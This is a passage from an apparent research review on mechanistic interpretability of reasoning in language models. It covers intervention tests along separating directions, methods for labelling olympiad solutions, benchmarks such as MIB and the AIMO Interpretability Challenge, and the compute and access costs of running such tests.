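Doubling the width lowers the capacity by about 30%, because the extra dimensions contain only noise. The baseline stays the same, so dividing by it wouldn't put the two models on a common scale. Comparing whether and when capacity rises above each model's own baseline is safer than comparing peak heights.

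#### Disturbing the separating direction

Suppose node 19 is node 5 OR node 6, node 5 is True and node 6 is False. Let q be a vector of length 1 along the direction that separates True from False for node 5 when the model evaluates node 19. The researchers take the model's vector h at that point, and the corresponding vector h′ from a tree where node 5 is False. They then replace only the part of h that lies along q:

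new h = h − (q·h)q + (q·h′)q

If the model relies on this direction, it should now write False for node 19. When node 6 is True, the same swap should leave the answer at True. A swap that made the model more likely to write False regardless of node 6 would fail this second check.

The test should use the format in which asterisks replace the expression, so that the model can't recover node 5's value from words it has just written. It also needs two comparisons, one with an equally large change in a random direction and one with a change along a direction fitted to shuffled labels.

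A direction can separate 256 vectors perfectly without meaning anything, so q must also work on trees that the researchers didn't use to find it. Chun and colleagues found that all left-hand children share a direction when the model reuses them. A height-5 tree has 15 such children, so 256 trees would provide 3,840 examples for estimating that direction.

If the swap has no effect, the model may have looked up node 5 again in a later layer. Researchers should repeat the swap across several layers and all the tokens of the step before concluding that the direction doesn't matter. If both models show the pulse but the swap works only in the 14B model, the geometry has transferred to the 72B model, but its role in the calculation may not have.

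### Reasoning with no fixed tree

Chun and colleagues list competition mathematics and program synthesis among the cases still to test. The model chooses its own steps in these tasks, so the labels must come from another source.

One way to test transfer is to use problems that come with programs for calculating their intermediate values. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of olympiad problems with such programs. One problem is about a triangle with adjustable side lengths, and its program first calculates the length CX. Researchers could generate 256 versions of this problem, label each by whether CX is above or below the median, and find where each written solution establishes CX and where it next uses it. Some solutions may use coordinates and never calculate CX, so the researchers would have to exclude these and report how many there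 were.

For other problems, two annotators could independently mark each claim in a solution, whether it is true, where the model establishes it and where it uses it again. They shouldn't see the activations. The researchers would then line up the solutions at those events instead of at line numbers. This labelling can go wrong in several ways:

- **Wrong truth values.** Capacity is very sensitive to these. In the ideal case, where all the signed vectors point in one direction and the capacity is 4, one wrong label among 256 halves it to 2.
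- **Wrong positions.** A model may settle a value before writing it down. Marks that are a few tokens off also spread a narrow peak into a low hill.
- **Missing steps.** Annotators can mark only what the model writes.
- **Differences in wording.** False claims may contain "not" more often, so the two groups may separate by vocabulary.

To measure the first two kinds of error, researchers can have the annotators label solutions to Boolean trees, for which the program computes the correct labels. They can also add errors to those labels to see how many it takes before the pulse disappears. To test the effect of wording, they can use pairs of problems in which the same sentence is true in one and false in the other because a number in the problem has changed.

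When a passage has two defensible readings, annotators who disagree about it may both be right, so researchers should keep both labels instead of taking a majority vote. For example, one reading of "employed or a student and over 40" requires the model to calculate "employed or a student" first, and the other requires it to calculate "a student and over 40" first. If only "employed or a student" becomes easier to separate when the model applies the rule, the model probably grouped those two conditions. If both combinations become easier to separate, different solutions may follow different readings. Researchers can then sort the solutions by their answers in the cases where the readings disagree.

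### Predicting behaviour on new data

A good explanation of a mechanism should help researchers predict what the model will do with unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* on 270 small transformers they trained to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could score perfectly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different answers for strings such as "))((", which the models never saw in training.

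The researchers looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, tracked the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. However, about a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head.

They also measured each predictor's AUROC, which is how often it ranks a nesting model above one that doesn't follow the rule (0.5 is chance). The table shows the results for models not used to fit the predictors.

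| Predictor | Random selection of models left out | Whole training settings left out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside the models helped mainly when their training settings were unfamiliar. A similar kind of head scored 0.76 in 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions.

The heads that predicted the nesting rule didn't always help models follow it. When the researchers made all the attention uniform, models with one type of these heads followed the rule more often. The effect of this change on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on new ones, so a transfer test should repeat its interventions on the new data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on artificial tasks with known rules and on hundreds of models. Individual heads also matter less in larger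 models, and researchers are unlikely to train hundreds of 72B models for comparison.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted which of a single model's answers would be right, so they did not need many models. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one of their five tasks, the model must decide whether a price lies between two limits, which amounts to two comparisons joined by AND.

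They found where the model represents an intermediate result on familiar prompts. They then copied that part of the activations from a new prompt into prompts the model had answered correctly, using a more general form of the swap described above. If the outputs changed as the proposed mechanism requires, they predicted that the model's answer to the new prompt was right. When the prices appeared in an unfamiliar currency format, this method had an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.631 for the model's own confidence. It did best on 8 of 10 such changes, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

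The method requires a proposed mechanism to start with, and its search assumes that the model stores the intermediate result in a linear form. Huang and colleagues also found that some features in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, perhaps because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Given this finding and the bracket results, causal effect and predictive value need separate tests.

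#### A shared benchmark

When researchers test transfer with their own methods and data, their results may differ for that reason alone. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes the tasks, the counterfactual prompts and the scoring, and keeps some test data private. Mueller and colleagues score circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and compare these circuits with random ones. A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate an intermediate variable. For example, if a method has located the carried digit, copying it from 30 + 47, where it is 0, into 17 + 25 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

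The results for that digit were poor. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best method produced the expected answer 65% of the time in its best layer, and in Gemma-2 2B no method did better than chance. The models may not use a carried digit at all, or they may represent it in a form these methods can't find. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on MIB used non-linear methods to locate variables substantially better. But a more flexible method can do part of the calculation itself, the same problem Palumbo and colleagues raised about complicated translation functions.

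MIB is useful for choosing a method, but it can't settle whether findings from logic tasks transfer, because it has no Boolean task and its largest language model has 8 billion parameters. Exact patching of every connection was already too slow for the two larger models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

#### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

This competition concerns much harder reasoning. Entrants receive an olympiad problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as rephrasing, renaming the variables or adding typos. They then predict whether the model will still be right after the change. On one problem, rephrasing cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%.

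The organisers planned 150 training problems and 30 private test problems, with at least eight of the best models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad. A separate track covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In early trials on one 8B model, a probe on the last token of the prompt was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the probe may have been no better than chance.

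Entrants in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge may use any signal, including token probabilities, so a winning method need not identify a mechanism. The private test would also give about 240 predictions from only 30 problems, and predictions about the same problem aren't independent. The challenge's website lists October 25, 2026 as the deadline for entries and December 11 as the workshop date. No results appear to be public yet.

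### Cost and access

A university group can run the 72B test. The weights take about 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so the model needs at least two 80-gigabyte GPUs and preferably more. Saving the activations of 256 trees at all 93 anchors and 80 layers takes only about 31 gigabytes. Li and colleagues trained the bracket models in around 25 GPU-hours. Repeated interventions on large models that write long solutions need far more compute, and Štefánik and colleagues offered teams up to 10,000 GPU-hours each.

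Access to models is a harder problem. With open weights, anyone can save activations, swap directions and repeat another group's experiment. But the strongest models are closed, and open models can be much weaker. In October, First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems in mathematics. The best closed system solved nine, while the system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none. Reviewers judged the Kimi K3 system generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025.

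Outsiders can vary the wording, order and difficulty of the problems they give a closed model and measure its answers, but they can't calculate manifold capacity, find a separating direction or test whether the model uses it. Companies also often show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so outsiders can't line up the steps. However, a company could run a published test on its own models and release the capacity curves and intervention results without the weights.
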